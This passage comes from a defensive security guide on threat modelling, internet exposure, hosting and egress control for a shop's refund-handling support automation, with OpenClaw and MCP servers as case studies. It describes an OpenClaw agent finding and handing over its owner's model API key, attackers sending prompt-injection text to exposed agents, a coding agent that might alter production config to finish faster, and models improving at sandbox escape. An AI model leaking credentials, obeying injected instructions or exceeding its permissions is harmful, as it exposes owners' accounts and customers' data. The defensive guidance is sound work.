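The study had no control group, so it can't show what the same staff would have achieved by spending two hours thinking about security in some other way. It covered one organisation and one method, and the participants were volunteers who knew its purpose. Many of the measures were quite ordinary. Stevens and colleagues count it in favour of threat modelling that the organisation had not introduced them despite following the applicable standards. A good checklist might also have led to the same second login step.

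Later research more often describes how companies model threats than measures the results. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees said threat modelling was part of their work, often in a light form. Verreydt and colleagues heard of a few attacks that threat modelling had prevented, including a ransomware attack on an organisation that had modelled the threats while choosing a product to buy. Their interviewees much more often reported that developers had become more aware of security. Most of these interviewees advocated threat modelling, yet one called its effectiveness "an article of faith".

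For the shop, this is enough to justify an hour of work but probably not a month of it.

### Threat models drafted with AI

Several research tools now draft threat models with language models. *Auspex* (2025) works from system diagrams. Eight experts reviewed its drafts and mostly agreed that the overall quality was good and the threats realistic. *AegisShield* (2025) compares generated threats with expert-written ones on measures such as length, readability and similarity. A draft can do well on these evaluations and still omit an important threat, because judging the threats on a list is easier than noticing a missing one.

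Researchers have also tested whether models can sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE categories. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best accuracy was 72 percent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". The models in the 2025 test are now old, and the 2026 test included small models adapted to telecommunications and security, so neither test is a good guide to the strongest models available. Sorting errors also matter less than they may seem to, since the shop needs the same refund limit even if a draft files the stolen payment token under tampering instead of elevation of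 privilege.

Invented threats waste more time. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses several AI agents to read a program's code and draft attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. To limit invented threats, it rejects any output that refers to a component the program doesn't have, and asks a human expert to mark false alarms. Its quality scores came from a panel of language models, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the drafts. A language model from a different family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6 percent of ratings, which supports the scores' consistency but doesn't replace an expert's check.

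A current model could probably draft most of the eight rows for version A from the data flow above. It couldn't confirm whether the payment system enforces the refund limit unless someone gave it the answer or access to the settings. The draft is therefore good preparation for the conversation with the payment administrator. The head of support still has to decide which losses he can accept.

### Outdated models and box-ticking

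Critics object that threat models go out of date, and the Dutch interviews largely support this. Everyone agreed that teams should repeat threat modelling periodically, but in practice teams mostly did it once. None of the organisations had tools that prompted a new review when a system changed. Verreydt and colleagues interviewed people who promote threat modelling, which makes these findings more credible.

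The shop can keep the threat model current by reopening it whenever someone gives the script another token, moves it to another machine or raises the refund limit, and certainly before version B replaces version A. To catch changes that nobody reported, the team can also reread the eight rows and repeat the test with the 201-euro refund at each renewal of the 90-day expiry date in the inventory.

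An old threat model is still useful if it includes its assumptions and a date. If it says the script handles 300 emails a day, a reviewer can ask whether that is still true. But an outdated threat model is worse than none if the reviewer approves a program because the model exists, without reading it.

Another objection is that compulsory threat modelling turns into form-filling. Many of the practitioners in the Dutch study preferred to persuade developers rather than compel them, because a team can produce a required document without thinking about the threats. The Threat Modeling Manifesto likewise values "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance". But leaving the matter to each team also has a drawback, since follow-up in the same organisations depended on the priorities of whoever owned the product. Some of these organisations required threat models for sensitive or critical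 applications.

A program that can pay out money belongs in that group, so the shop should require a threat model for it. The reviewer can discourage form-filling by asking the employee to explain one row of the table and demonstrate the control it lists, which is hard to do if the table was copied.

Teams may also find the method too much work. Almost all the developers Kaur and colleagues interviewed considered threats informally, as they came to mind, since many were volunteers with little time. About half mainly recorded threats in public lists of open tasks. These lists are convenient, but their separate entries make it hard to see how the threats to a whole system fit together. As a compromise, one large project's security team turned a full threat model into a checklist for all code reviewers, and often updated it when somebody reported a new flaw.

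### When one page is enough

Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide* says, "If you simply ask those Four Questions, you're threat modeling." Companies need a short method like this because they can't analyse everything at length. Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?* reports a survey result that most companies, whatever their size, create between 10 and 100 threat models a year. A company that discovers 200 unlisted programs would need about 123 hours to spend 37 minutes on each.

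One page is enough when the data flow fits in a paragraph, the program holds no access to money or large amounts of personal data, and the team can undo the worst likely mistake within a day or so. The page should contain:

- the data flow and its trust boundaries
- the worst plausible outcome, with a figure if possible
- the controls, and when someone last tested them
- the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk
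- the changes that would reopen the question

The script that copies orders into the accounts at night meets these conditions if it can access only the orders. Version A doesn't meet them because, although its data flow is short, it can reach 40,000 customer records and a payment system. NIST suggests more rigorous assessment where software protects sensitive data or manages credentials, so Version A needs the full table and an outside check. If the team removed its payment token and had it only draft refunds for a person to approve, the table would no longer need the rows for the most damaging threats, but the customer records would still make the table longer than one page.

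## Closing or shielding what the internet can reach

Two of the eight threats to version A, a flood of calls and a break-in through the small web server, start at its public address. A stranger would have to find that address before attempting either one.

### How strangers find an exposed program

Most of the internet still uses IPv4 addresses, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Padilla recounts that in 2013 the makers of a scanner called ZMap showed it could try all of them in under an hour over a fast connection, at a rate of more than a million addresses a second.

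Researchers at Bitsight, a company that rates other firms' security from the outside, could scan the internet for a single program on a single port in a few hours and repeat the scan daily, according to Cruz in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Bitsight's full scans take much longer because they try hundreds of ports.

Many attackers can find exposed servers without scanning for them. Shodan and similar search engines store the results of their own scans, and anyone can search them for a page title or a type of software. Attackers can also search certificate logs. A website needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and the organisations that issue certificates record them in public logs. Padilla found MCP servers by searching these logs for names containing "mcp". If a team orders a certificate for a test server with "refunds" in its name, that name becomes public too.

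The tunnel makes the shop's program slightly harder to find. A scan of numeric addresses reaches only the tunnelling company's servers, which relay a call only if it includes the program's full web address. An attacker would have to guess the name or collect it, for example from a certificate log. The shop's name won't be in the log if one certificate covers all the tunnelling company's customers. Fewer strangers will call the program as a result, but it still answers any who do.

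There is little current evidence on how soon the first attack comes. Cruz quotes an operator who set up a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, on the port used by the AI agent OpenClaw. The first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers sent text meant to steer the language model, while more skilled ones ignored the model and tried to bypass the login or run commands directly. This was one decoy imitating a program that was in the news, so it doesn't give a typical time. Still, a team that opens a port for an afternoon's test shouldn't assume that nobody will notice.

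In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems at American water and wastewater utilities, gHale (2026) reports in *Feds’ Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure*. Many of the utilities had connected industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment such as pumps, directly to a cellular modem. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. Utilities lost the ability to monitor and control their equipment, and some had to interrupt operations.

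### What US agencies must do

In June 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 23-02*, a directive that federal civilian agencies must follow. It covers management interfaces that exist only to let authorised people administer equipment or the network itself, such as the web page where an administrator configures a router.

If the internet can reach such an interface, the agency has 14 days to act, counted from when it finds the interface or hears about it from CISA, which scans for them. It must do at least one of the following:

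- remove the interface from the internet, so that people can reach it only from the internal network
- put a separate checkpoint in front of the interface that decides who may connect

CISA prefers the checkpoint, as part of a "zero trust" design, which treats every network as possibly compromised and checks each request.

The checkpoint has to be separate because a login page is part of the software it protects. If a flaw in that software lets an attacker skip the login, a strong password doesn't help. A proxy on another machine can block the attacker before they reach the flawed code. CISA gives this reason in its guidance on the directive, but accepts that removal may be the quicker first step. An agency that can't meet the deadline must submit a plan to fix the problem within the same 14 days.

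The directive applies to routers, firewalls, server management cards and similar equipment. It excludes web applications and customer portals for managing cloud services. The shop isn't a federal agency, its laptop isn't covered equipment, and its public address receives notices about new mail, not an administrator's commands. A reviewer can use the directive's reasoning and deadline, but can't tell the support team that it binds them.

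BOD 23-02 still appears to be in force. The ten directives CISA closed in January 2026 were emergency directives, a different instrument (Greig, *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives*). In June 2026, CISA announced a new binding directive, BOD 26-04, which builds on two older ones about security updates. The announcement doesn't mention BOD 23-02 (CISA, 2026).

The new directive makes exposure one of four factors that set the deadline for installing a fix. The others are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If all four apply, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already used it to break in. By comparison, the fix that nobody installed on the shop's laptop had been available for eight months. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the directive's timelines,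 which the law firm Wiley Rein calls "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

### One exposed server, many machines

Exposure is especially dangerous when a program controls other machines, because anyone who takes over the program can control them too. Two attacks that predate the current wave of AI agents show how far the damage can spread.

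Salt, an open-source tool from SaltStack, lets administrators manage many servers by sending commands from a central machine called the master. In April 2020 the security company F-Secure disclosed two flaws in Salt. Anyone who could connect to a master could use them to skip the login and run commands with full privileges on the master and every server it managed. F-Secure's scan had found more than 6,000 masters reachable from the internet. SaltStack had released a fix the day before the disclosure, but within days attackers broke into servers belonging to the publishing platform Ghost and the phone operating system LineageOS.

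Administrators who had limited the master's ports to their own servers were much safer, even if they were slow to install the fix.

Kaseya's VSA is a similar tool that IT service companies use to maintain their customers' computers. On July 2, 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers that these companies ran themselves. Through the servers, they installed REvil ransomware on customers' computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served.

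No fix existed on the day of the attack, so installing updates promptly would not have helped. Kaseya told its customers to switch their servers off. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers had warned Kaseya about a flaw that April, saw the number of VSA servers on the internet fall from more than 2,200 to fewer than 140 in two days. Most of those customers could evidently take their servers offline at short notice, though they then had to do without the tool.

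### What OpenClaw is, and how it ended up online

An AI agent can concentrate access in a similar way, on a smaller scale. OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own hardware, began as a hobby project by Peter Steinberger and was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that visible installations grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

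The owner configures and instructs the agent through a control panel, which opens in a browser and normally uses port 18789. The panel is a management interface, and whoever controls it can use everything the agent can. Cruz tried this on his own installation by asking the agent for its configuration file. The file didn't contain the secret key for his language model account, but when he asked again, the agent searched the machine, found the key and gave it to him.

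OpenClaw's documentation recommends keeping the panel off the internet and reaching a remote installation through an encrypted connection, according to Censys. But many people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, and renting a server and leaving the panel open was an easy way to do it. OpenClaw blocked unencrypted connections to the panel from other machines, so people turned on a setting that removed the check. It also required a password or token, but accepted the single letter "a". Other people placed a relay on the same machine, which made every visitor look like a local user.

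Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default. Censys writes that it does, but the security rating firm SecurityScorecard found the opposite, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Cruz describes a set-up step where the user chooses, so the setting may depend on the version or how it was installed. A reviewer should check the setting on the machine itself.

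### Why the counts differ

Three companies counted exposed installations within about two weeks of each other. Their results range from 21,639 to 40,214, partly because they counted different things. The SecurityScorecard figures below come from Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*.

| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31, 2026 | Search for page titles with the two earlier names | 21,639 instances |
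| Bitsight (Cruz) | January 27 to February 8, 2026 | Daily scans of port 18789, added up over the period | More than 30,000 distinct instances |
| SecurityScorecard (Techzine) | Start of its research, published February 9, 2026 | Search for page titles | 24,034 instances |
| SecurityScorecard (Techzine) | End of the same research | Search for the panel's browser icon | 40,214 instances |
| SecurityScorecard (Techzine) | Same research | Network addresses with an exposed control panel | 28,663 addresses |

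Bitsight's figure is a running total, so it includes installations that were online for only one day. The Censys figure is closer to a snapshot, but its search didn't include the name OpenClaw, which was then one day old. Bitsight's scan missed panels that had moved from port 18789, whereas a title search can find them on any port. An icon search still works after the software is renamed, which may be one reason that search found so many more. One network address can also host several installations.

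None of these figures measures how many agents a stranger could take over. Most of the panels Censys found still required a token. SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 instances vulnerable to an attacker running commands on the machine. SiliconANGLE puts the exploitable share at 63 percent, but 12,812 is 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses and 32 percent of the 40,214 instances, so that percentage must be calculated from a different total.

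The figures also don't show how many of the installations belonged to companies. SecurityScorecard found 45 percent on Alibaba Cloud, a hosting provider where individuals can rent a machine as easily as companies can. But Cruz traced some installations to healthcare, finance, insurance and government. On the other hand, the counts leave out agents behind tunnels. Many owners reportedly use a Cloudflare tunnel, though Censys knows of no authoritative figure for how many do.

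### Why a closed port did not stop one attack

In January 2026, an owner who had followed the documentation and kept the panel off the internet could still lose control of the agent by clicking a malicious link. According to Techzine, the click gave the attacker the login token and full control of the agent, even if the agent accepted only local connections. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

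The attack works because the owner's browser can open both the agent's control panel and web pages written by strangers. Closing the port blocks connections from other machines, but the browser runs on the same machine as the agent. A crafted link can therefore make the browser send the token to the attacker and relay the attacker's commands to the agent. The traffic that crosses the firewall looks like ordinary web browsing.

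OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw on January 29, but most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions. Owners whose agents weren't reachable from the internet needed the update just as much, although no one scanning from outside could have warned them.

### Servers that offer tools to AI agents

Other exposed programs, such as MCP servers, accept calls from AI agents. In his July 2026 study, Padilla confirmed 640 public MCP servers and tested 414 of them for security flaws. Of those 414, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth, the standard for authorising outside apps. He also confirmed 68 flaws by hand and reported them to the software's maintainers.

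In one case, a server offered a tool that would fetch any web address a caller supplied. Padilla gave it an internal address where machines at a large cloud provider can obtain credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested the server had tried to connect. He went no further. The eventual fix limited the tool to approved sites. Before that, a stranger could have used the public server to reach systems with no public address.

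The 91.8 percent figure counts servers without OAuth, some of which may still require a password or key. In the July 21 scan, 106 of 464 servers, or 23 percent, let callers use tools without any credential. The sample probably overstates the problem, since Padilla left out servers that immediately rejected his requests. He worked alone and hasn't yet measured how often his automated tests raise false alarms.

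Other studies got quite different results because they sampled servers differently. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,973 live servers found through search engines for exposed machines. About 41 percent required no authentication, 29 percent used a fixed token or key, and 30 percent used OAuth. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) instead took servers from two public directories, and 63 of the 76 reachable servers required authentication.

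The hosting platform may explain much of that difference. One platform in Sohail's sample puts a login in front of every server it hosts. Of its 56 servers, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect, while only 10 of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere required one. Sohail acknowledges that more careful developers may prefer that platform. Still, a company can more easily make a login the default on its own hosting platform than persuade every team to add one.

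Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues were able to fully test 119 of the servers that used it, and every one had at least one flaw in how it handled logins. This supports CISA's preference for a checkpoint outside the program, though someone has to configure and update that checkpoint too.

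Censys also produced the earlier estimate of more than 21,000 public MCP servers. That estimate dates from May 2026 and is separate from the company's January count of 21,639 OpenClaw installations.

### Choosing a remedy for the shop

gHale reports that CISA advises organisations to start by checking whether anyone needs a system to be exposed. An organisation should remove access that nobody needs and route the rest through a secure gateway or another centrally managed system. Someone should be able to say what each open port is for, although an open port isn't proof of a flaw.

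The choice of remedy depends mainly on who has to connect.

| Remedy | Who can still connect | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody from outside | Old test servers and forgotten control panels | Whatever depended on the connection stops working |
| Private network | People and machines that the company has enrolled | A control panel that a few employees use | A stolen or infected laptop on the network can also connect |
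| Authenticating proxy | Anyone who passes a check on a separate machine | A tool that staff or partners use from many places | The proxy needs its own updates and configuration |
| Outbound polling | Nobody from outside, because the program makes every connection itself | A program that only waits for news from another service | News arrives with a delay |

The mail provider is the only outsider with a reason to call the shop's program. It can't join the shop's private network or enter a code from a phone on a proxy's login page. If the provider signs each call, a proxy could check the signature instead, but the shop would then have to maintain the proxy just to receive notices of new email.

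Outbound polling suits the shop better. The script checks the mail provider for new mail once a minute and no longer needs a public address. That makes 1,440 requests a day for 300 emails, which is wasteful but a light load. Polling delays each email by an average of 30 seconds, which few customers will notice. If the laptop is closed, the mail stays in the mailbox until the script runs again.

The employee can make the change in this order:

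1. Change the script to collect mail, and check that customers still get replies.
2. Cancel the mail provider's notifications to the old address.
3. Uninstall the web server and the tunnelling software, and delete the address from the shop's account with the tunnelling company.
4. Replace all three tokens, because someone may have copied them while the address was open.
5. Try the old address from a phone that is not on the company's network.

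She should keep the laptop's logs until someone has checked them for signs of a break-in. If there are any, the team should disconnect the laptop and revoke the tokens immediately, even though staff would then have to answer the mail by hand. If there are none, the 14 days in CISA's directive are a reasonable upper limit, though a change this small should take much less time.

The last step is easy to skip, since the script works just as well with the old address still open. The team can repeat the step whenever it renews the program's entry in the inventory, because somebody may have reinstalled the tunnel by then to test something.

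Polling leaves the tokens on the laptop, and version B would still read any instructions hidden in an email.

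## Choosing where the automation runs and what it may contact

After the switch to polling, strangers can no longer connect to the support team's program, but it still runs on an employee's laptop. An attacker who takes over the laptop gets the program's three tokens, and taking over the program gives an attacker access to much of what the employee can reach.

### Why a work laptop is a poor host

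A program normally runs with the rights of the person who starts it. On the support employee's laptop, it can open her documents and often the files where her browser stores her logged-in sessions. An intruder who copies a session can use the staff portal as her without her password. The program also has her laptop's network access, so if the laptop can connect to the accounts server, the program can too.

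The same is true of AI agents that write code. SSW's *Do you use GitHub Copilot CLI in a secure dockerised environment?* lists what the coding agent Copilot can reach when a developer runs it directly on her machine: the entire file system, the keys she uses to log in to servers, all her code repositories and any secrets in her system settings. Version A's code doesn't use this kind of access, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in the code could.

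The laptop also puts the program at risk. The employee uses it to open customers' attachments and browse the web, and either activity could infect it with the token-stealing malware described in the threat model.

The IT department updates and monitors the laptop, which is a real advantage over a forgotten server that nobody maintains. But the department set up the laptop for a person who reads email all day, and such a machine will occasionally run something malicious.

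### Why a jump box does not repair an untrusted device

The NCSC calls it "browse-up" when someone administers a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. An intruder on that device can send any command the administrator can, and the commands arrive from the right account over the right connection. Nobody can therefore trust the system more than the devices that control it. The NCSC extends this argument to devices that operate a system, and mentions services that handle payments or personal data. The support program handles both from a laptop that also opens email from strangers.

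A common proposal is to add a jump box, or bastion host. Administrators log in to this well-protected machine first, then use it to connect to the system they want to control. The support team could leave its program on the laptop and send all refund requests through a jump box.

The NCSC considers it a misconception that a jump box adds trust. Malware on the employee's laptop can steal the login for the jump box and use it. Requiring a code from a phone doesn't solve the problem, because the malware can wait until the employee has logged in and then take over the open session, as criminals do with online banking. A jump box does help a company monitor what administrators do and reduces the number of connection types that have to be open. The shop could see an intruder's refunds in the jump box's log, but they would look like the program's own.

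The NCSC instead recommends "browse-down", in which an administrator works on a clean device and opens web pages and external email only in a separate environment, such as a remote machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Malware that arrives by email then has to break out of that environment to reach the administrative work.

It matters which activity goes inside the virtual machine, because whoever controls the laptop's main operating system can generally read the files and memory of any virtual machine on it. If the employee ran the refund program in a virtual machine and kept reading email outside it, her laptop would be protected from the program, but malware on the laptop could still get the tokens.

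Moving the program to a server doesn't help much either if she logs in to it from the same laptop to edit the script, because malware on the laptop could use her login to change the refund rules.

### Management bypass, supplier access and missing updates

Three more of the NCSC's anti-patterns can undo a good choice of host.

Management bypass occurs when a company protects a system's ordinary traffic with several layers of defence but leaves an easier route through the connections that administrators use. Suppose the shop moves its script to a server that accepts no connections from outside, but any staff laptop can still open the hosting platform's control panel, where a single password gives access to the server's command line. An attacker with that password can bypass the firewall. The shop also needs to protect the place where it stores the script's code, because anyone who can change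 that code controls what the server runs after the next update.

The NCSC recommends dividing the administrative network into layers that match those of the ordinary network. Each layer gets its own credentials, each trust boundary gets its own jump box, and the company restricts traffic between the two networks. A reviewer can spot an administrative network that lacks these layers by checking the network diagram for a single switch where management connections from every layer meet.

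If the shop hired an agency to maintain the script and gave it a login to the internal network, that would create uncontrolled third-party access. The agency needs to reach only one program. If nothing but its promise keeps it out of other systems, an attacker who breaks into the agency can break into the shop too, much as the Kaseya attack spread from IT service companies to their customers. The NCSC advises companies to enforce the limit technically, require a second login step, forbid shared logins and open the connection only while someone is working on a support ticket. It also suggests asking suppliers how they stop an attacker from moving between clients. After an incident, the shop should be able to tell which agency employee ran each command.

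A system becomes unpatchable when staff are afraid to stop it. Each postponed update makes the next maintenance session longer and riskier, so they postpone that too. The NCSC recommends designing systems so that staff can update them in small steps, with spare capacity to keep the service running and a realistic copy for testing.

Since the switch to polling, an administrator can stop the support program for ten minutes to install an update without losing any mail, even though the program seems to need to run around the clock. The shop needs a test copy with its own mailbox and a test payment account, but it probably doesn't need a spare server.

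### Microsoft's conditions for trying OpenClaw

In February 2026 Microsoft advised companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and called it "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation". OpenClaw reads text from strangers, has lasting access to accounts, and can download add-ons and run them with whatever access its host has. It also keeps notes and settings between sessions, so an attacker's instruction can survive a restart.

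Microsoft thinks most organisations may do best not to deploy it. For those that want a trial, it sets five minimum conditions:

- Run the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work, and treat that environment as disposable.
- Create accounts, tokens and data only for the agent, use no sensitive data and replace the tokens regularly.
- Check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources.
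- Back up its saved state so that staff can rebuild it quickly.
- Reinstall it regularly, and rebuild it immediately if it behaves strangely.

Backing up only the agent's workspace folder leaves out its credentials, so staff have to enter them again after a rebuild. Backing up the whole OpenClaw folder avoids this, but anyone who steals the backup gets the tokens in it. Restoring that backup after a break-in could also bring back tokens the attacker already has.

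These conditions are based on the assumption that an agent browsing the web and installing extensions will eventually process something malicious. Microsoft sells many of the monitoring products it recommends in the same post, but a company can follow the isolation advice without buying any of them.

Version B has three fixed tools and installs no add-ons, so "untrusted code" describes it less well than it describes OpenClaw. But it still reads strangers' text while holding lasting credentials. The shop could try it under Microsoft's conditions with invented customers and a test payment account, but it couldn't answer real customers under those conditions because that work requires their data.

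### Comparing the hosts

The table compares six hosts for a small program such as version A.

| Host | What an intruder in the program can reach | Cost | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work laptop | The program's tokens, plus the employee's files, sessions and network access | Nothing extra | IT updates the laptop, but nobody updates the program, which stops when the lid closes |
| Container on the laptop | The tokens, plus the folders and connections that the container allows | Little or nothing | Someone has to rebuild the container to update the software in it |
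| Virtual machine on the laptop | The tokens, the virtual machine's files and often the laptop's network | Memory, and sometimes a licence | A second operating system needs updates |
| Separate device | The tokens, the device's files and whatever its network allows | A small computer | Someone has to update the device and remember that it exists |
| Managed server | The tokens and the connections that the company permits | A share of a server and of an administrator's time | The IT department's usual updates and monitoring |
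| Vendor-hosted service | The tokens and data that the company hands over | A subscription or usage fees | The vendor maintains the machines, while the company manages access and the contract |

A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let an intruder escape the container. According to SSW, Copilot in a container can access the current project but not the developer's home folder or login keys. *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes a test with an MCP server that gives its clients access to the machine it runs on. The researchers asked the server for a file that lists user accounts. The server was running in a container. Without one, anyone able to connect could have requested sensitive files from the host machine itself.

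A container can protect the files on a developer's computer, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do in services it can log in to. An agent with the shop's payment token can issue refunds from a container just as it can from the laptop. SSW concludes that a developer can safely let a contained agent use all its tools without asking, because the worst case is limited to the current project, but that reasoning applies only to local files.

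A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, so an intruder generally needs a rarer kind of flaw to escape from it. A separate device shares nothing with the laptop and also meets Microsoft's isolation condition. But if the employee plugs it into the office network, it may still be able to reach the accounts server, and if she tells nobody, the company has one more unmanaged machine.

Outside hosting can save a lot of upkeep. The NCSC says a company is probably better off letting its cloud provider update operating systems, unless the company can install updates faster itself. Companies lose this benefit when they rent bare machines and rebuild their old data centre on them, another of the six anti-patterns. For a short script, the shop could use a service that runs the code and maintains everything beneath it.

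With outside hosting, tokens and customer data leave the company's own systems. Developers can run coding agents locally or on an outside host. Copilot's cloud sessions run on GitHub's infrastructure, separate from the developer's machine and from other sessions, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for the Command Line*. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* describes the local sandbox as weaker but free and fast, and the cloud sandbox as stronger but billed.

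A managed server is the best fit for version A if the shop already has one. The script needs so little computing power that the administrator's time will probably cost more than the machine.

### What Windows can isolate now

Companies whose agents have to stay on laptops got new options in 2026. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which run an agent, or only the code it produces, under a list of permitted files and network destinations. The agent does not control the list. In an example from the October release announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent updating a website may read the production server's configuration but can't change it, even if the agent works out that doing so would be the fastest way to finish.

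MXC offers several kinds of isolation. Process isolation keeps the agent's code in the user's environment but limits which files and sites it can reach. Session isolation runs the agent under its own user account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. The separate account also lets the company tell the agent's actions from the user's. A micro-VM is a very small virtual machine for riskier code. Microsoft wants micro-VMs partly because language models are getting better at escaping from restricted environments (sandboxes).

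By October, only some of this was finished:

| Feature | Announced in June 2026 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Early preview | Generally available on Windows 11 |
| Session isolation | Early preview, without an interactive desktop | Included as an option |
| Linux containers | Planned | Generally available in Windows since September, and an option in MXC |
| Micro-VM | Planned | Experimental |
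| Central control through Intune, Microsoft's device management service | Part of the design | Due "soon" |

Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) is the source for the status of process isolation and Intune. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) lists the session, Linux and micro-VM options, and reports that Windows 11 version 24H2 is the oldest version Microsoft supports for process isolation. Pogorelec's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that administrators can use Intune to turn off Linux containers or restrict them to approved sources.

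Microsoft also offers Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a disposable cloud PC instead of the employee's machine. It was already available in June.

Some central control was available earlier for one product, GitHub Copilot. In June, GitHub (2026) said companies could use Intune and similar services to enforce settings for Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC. At that point the sandbox covered only the shell commands that Copilot started.

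How well MXC would withstand an attack is less clear. In June, Microsoft announced that OpenClaw now ran "securely" on Windows with MXC, but the documentation for its preview code warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies allowed too much. According to the online notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, the day before the stable release, without changing any isolation methods at that time. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents rather than against a determined attacker. Researchers at Origin examined the preview's source code and described ten isolation methods, but they didn't test whether any of them could withstand an attack.

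For a developer with a coding agent, process isolation is clearly better than none. It wouldn't make the laptop a suitable host for the refund program, because MXC restricts what the contained program can do to the laptop, and the tokens are also at risk from malware elsewhere on it.

### Limiting what the program may contact

Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. An intruder usually wants to download more tools and send stolen data elsewhere, and both require outgoing connections. If egress control blocks those connections, access to a customer database is less useful to the intruder, who can't get the records out.

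Microsoft's OpenClaw advice is to restrict outbound access to known destinations that the business needs, and CodeReport Global likewise recommends that developers start with all of it denied. For the support program, an administrator would:

1. block every outgoing connection from the program's host
2. allow the few destinations that the data flow in the threat model requires
3. run the program with test orders, check what the filter blocked and add only destinations that someone can explain
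4. send an alert whenever the filter blocks something after that

The last step is worthwhile because version A always contacts the same few services. If it tries to reach a file-sharing site, either someone has changed it or an intruder is using its host. The same alert would be useless on an employee's laptop because people visit new sites every day.

A firewall can filter by numeric address, but large online services change their addresses often and may share them with other customers. A proxy can filter by name instead. The program sends the proxy a request to connect to the payment system, and the proxy checks the name against its list. This only works if the firewall also blocks every connection that bypasses the proxy. MXC's preview didn't block these connections on Linux and macOS. According to the notes on MXC, the documentation had changed by October, and a program that tries to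 bypass the proxy now can't connect to anything. MXC still can't filter by site name itself on macOS, so developers there need a proxy for that.

One filter is enough if someone maintains it. The NCSC describes running two firewalls with identical rules in series as an anti-pattern, because the second mostly adds work.

A network exception can easily allow more access than intended. Copilot's local sandbox can work with a credential proxy, and one such set-up requires the user to switch on "Allow local network". GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* warns that this opens the private network as well as the connection to the proxy. An administrator who approved the setting just for the proxy could also give the sandbox access to every printer and file server in the office.

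Even an exact list leaves routes open, because an intruder can misuse the services on it:

| Allowed destination | Why the program needs it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | To collect and answer email | An intruder can email customer records to any address |
| Customer database | To look up orders | An intruder can read whatever the program's account can read |
| Payment system | To issue refunds | An intruder can pay refunds, or hide data in a payment's description |
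| Log server | To record each refund | An intruder can add false entries |
| Language model provider (version B only) | To choose a reply and a tool | Customer data reaches the provider, and an intruder may be able to upload records to an account of his own there |

Of the destinations the automation may contact, the mail provider is the one through which the most data could leak. At 200 bytes per record, all 40,000 customer records come to 8 megabytes, which fits in one email attachment, so limiting the number of outgoing emails would do little to prevent theft. The threat model's limit of 500 database lookups a day helps more because it slows how fast records can be taken from the database, before they reach the mailbox.

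Stolen data can also leave through name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a program asks a server to translate the site's name into a numeric address. An intruder can look up a name that contains stolen data and belongs to a domain he owns, and the lookup eventually reaches his server. The administrator can prevent this by having the proxy look up only the names on the list.

No network filter can distinguish a proper refund from a fraudulent one, because both go to the same address. CodeReport Global makes the same point about MXC. A sandbox can block a connection, but it can't control what a logged-in account may do in the service it connects to. The refund limits in the payment system are therefore still necessary.

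Egress control also needs upkeep. When the mail provider moves to a new address, the program stops until somebody updates the list of allowed destinations, and a tired administrator may respond by allowing all of them. Neither Microsoft nor CodeReport Global gives figures for how often such lists stop a theft. But for a program with four or five fixed destinations, the list takes perhaps an hour to set up, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

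### Moving the support program

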